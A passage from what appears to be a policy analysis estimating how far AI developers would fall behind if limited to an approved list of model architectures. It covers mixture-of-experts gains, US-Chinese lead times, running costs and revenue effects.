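| Chinese behind US models, average since 2023 | 7 months | 4.3x | 8.7x |

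The last gap comes from Epoch AI, which found that it had varied between 4 and 14 months.

A leading developer could give up a gain the size of Moonshot's 1.16x and usually keep its place. Losing a 2x gain would put it about 3 months behind, enough to lose the top position, but it would still be ahead of the open models. A developer without mixture of experts would be 9 months behind at 3x software progress. Customers could then download a better model and run it themselves.

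These comparisons assume that one company accepts the limit alone. If all the leading US companies accepted it together, none would lose ground to the others, so their lead over Chinese developers would matter more. They could forgo about 4x before losing that lead if it is seven months, the average, but only 2.3x if it is four months, the minimum. Developers of open models publish their designs, so a list that admitted any architecture already in public use would slow US companies much less than one with a fixed date.

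Automated research could change both sides of the comparison. If it raised software progress to 100x a year, a 77x gain would equal only 9 months of progress. But each month would also bring far more progress, so a lead of a few weeks might matter more than it does now. The historical gaps come from a period when people did most of the research, and they may not last if one company automates much faster than the others.

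### Errors in converting a gain into a cost

Scale-dependent gains are easy to count twice. The early transformer's lead over the LSTM grows about 1.6x a year through compute growth alone, and the 3x a year of software progress probably includes some of that growth. A developer that keeps the transformer should measure effective compute against the transformer, and then the 1.6x isn't a separate source of growth. Removing all of it lowers software progress from 3x to 1.9x a year and g from 12.3 to 7.7. The delay from giving up a 7x gain then rises from 9 months to 11.

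For a ban on the transformer itself, the larger g is appropriate because M and g need the same baseline. The 77x gain is measured against the LSTM, so the growth rate should be too. Combining it with a growth rate measured against a modern design would make the estimated delay too long.

M can also grow while the limit is in force. By Tian and colleagues' formula, the gain from mixture of experts would rise about 15% a year as compute grows. A 7x gain would become 14x in five years, and the delay would rise from 9 months to 13. This assumes the formula holds far beyond the range of models it was based on, and some theoretical work suggests the gain could stay constant. The transformer's gain grew much faster, which is why the delay for the 2016 list rose from 21 months to 34 in six years.

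For the same reason, a limit would slow large developers more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the companies using the most compute have seen efficiency gains of tens of thousands of times, while small developers have gained about as much from better algorithms as from better hardware. Tian's formula puts the gain from mixture of experts at 4.5x at 10^20 FLOP and 7.2x at 10^22, equivalent to delays of 7 and 9 months. Estimates from university-sized experiments will therefore tend to be too low for a leading company.

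The formula leaves out running costs. The dense model that matched Ling-mini-beta used about seven times as many parameters for each token, so a developer limited to dense models would do roughly seven times as much arithmetic for every answer as a competitor with an equally good mixture of experts. Under the 2019 list with all details frozen, the developer would also have to use the original form of attention. For a model with DeepSeek-V3's dimensions, that means storing 4 MB for each token of context instead of 70 KB. The attention change alone would delay training by close to zero, but the developer couldn't sell long-context services at prices near its competitors'. Reinforcement learning would also be more expensive, because much of its computing budget goes to generating text.

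A delay on benchmarks is also a poor measure of lost revenue. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that four companies were within 25 points of one another in March on a leaderboard where people vote between two answers. By the chess rating formula that such leaderboards use, a 25-point lead means winning about 54% of the votes. Even DeepSeek, 79 points behind Anthropic, would win about 39% of the votes against it. According to the report, competition is moving to cost, reliability and performance in particular fields. An investment strategist quoted in Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) thinks a company can succeed without the highest-performing model.

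The commercial loss can also be larger than the delay suggests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that no one used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, despite the attention it received, but that the open models of mid-2026 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that produced most of Anthropic's growth. If this is right, revenue depends on whether a model is good enough for a particular job. A 4-month delay could cost a company a whole market if its competitors' models became good enough first, but very little if its own model already was.

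Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects that a single number for the gap between open and closed models hides which capabilities they have. A developer estimating its own loss would do better to calculate the delay separately for each task its customers pay for. Losing reasoning training would probably delay a company that sells coding agents by much more than the 11-month average, while a company that sells writing assistance might hardly notice.
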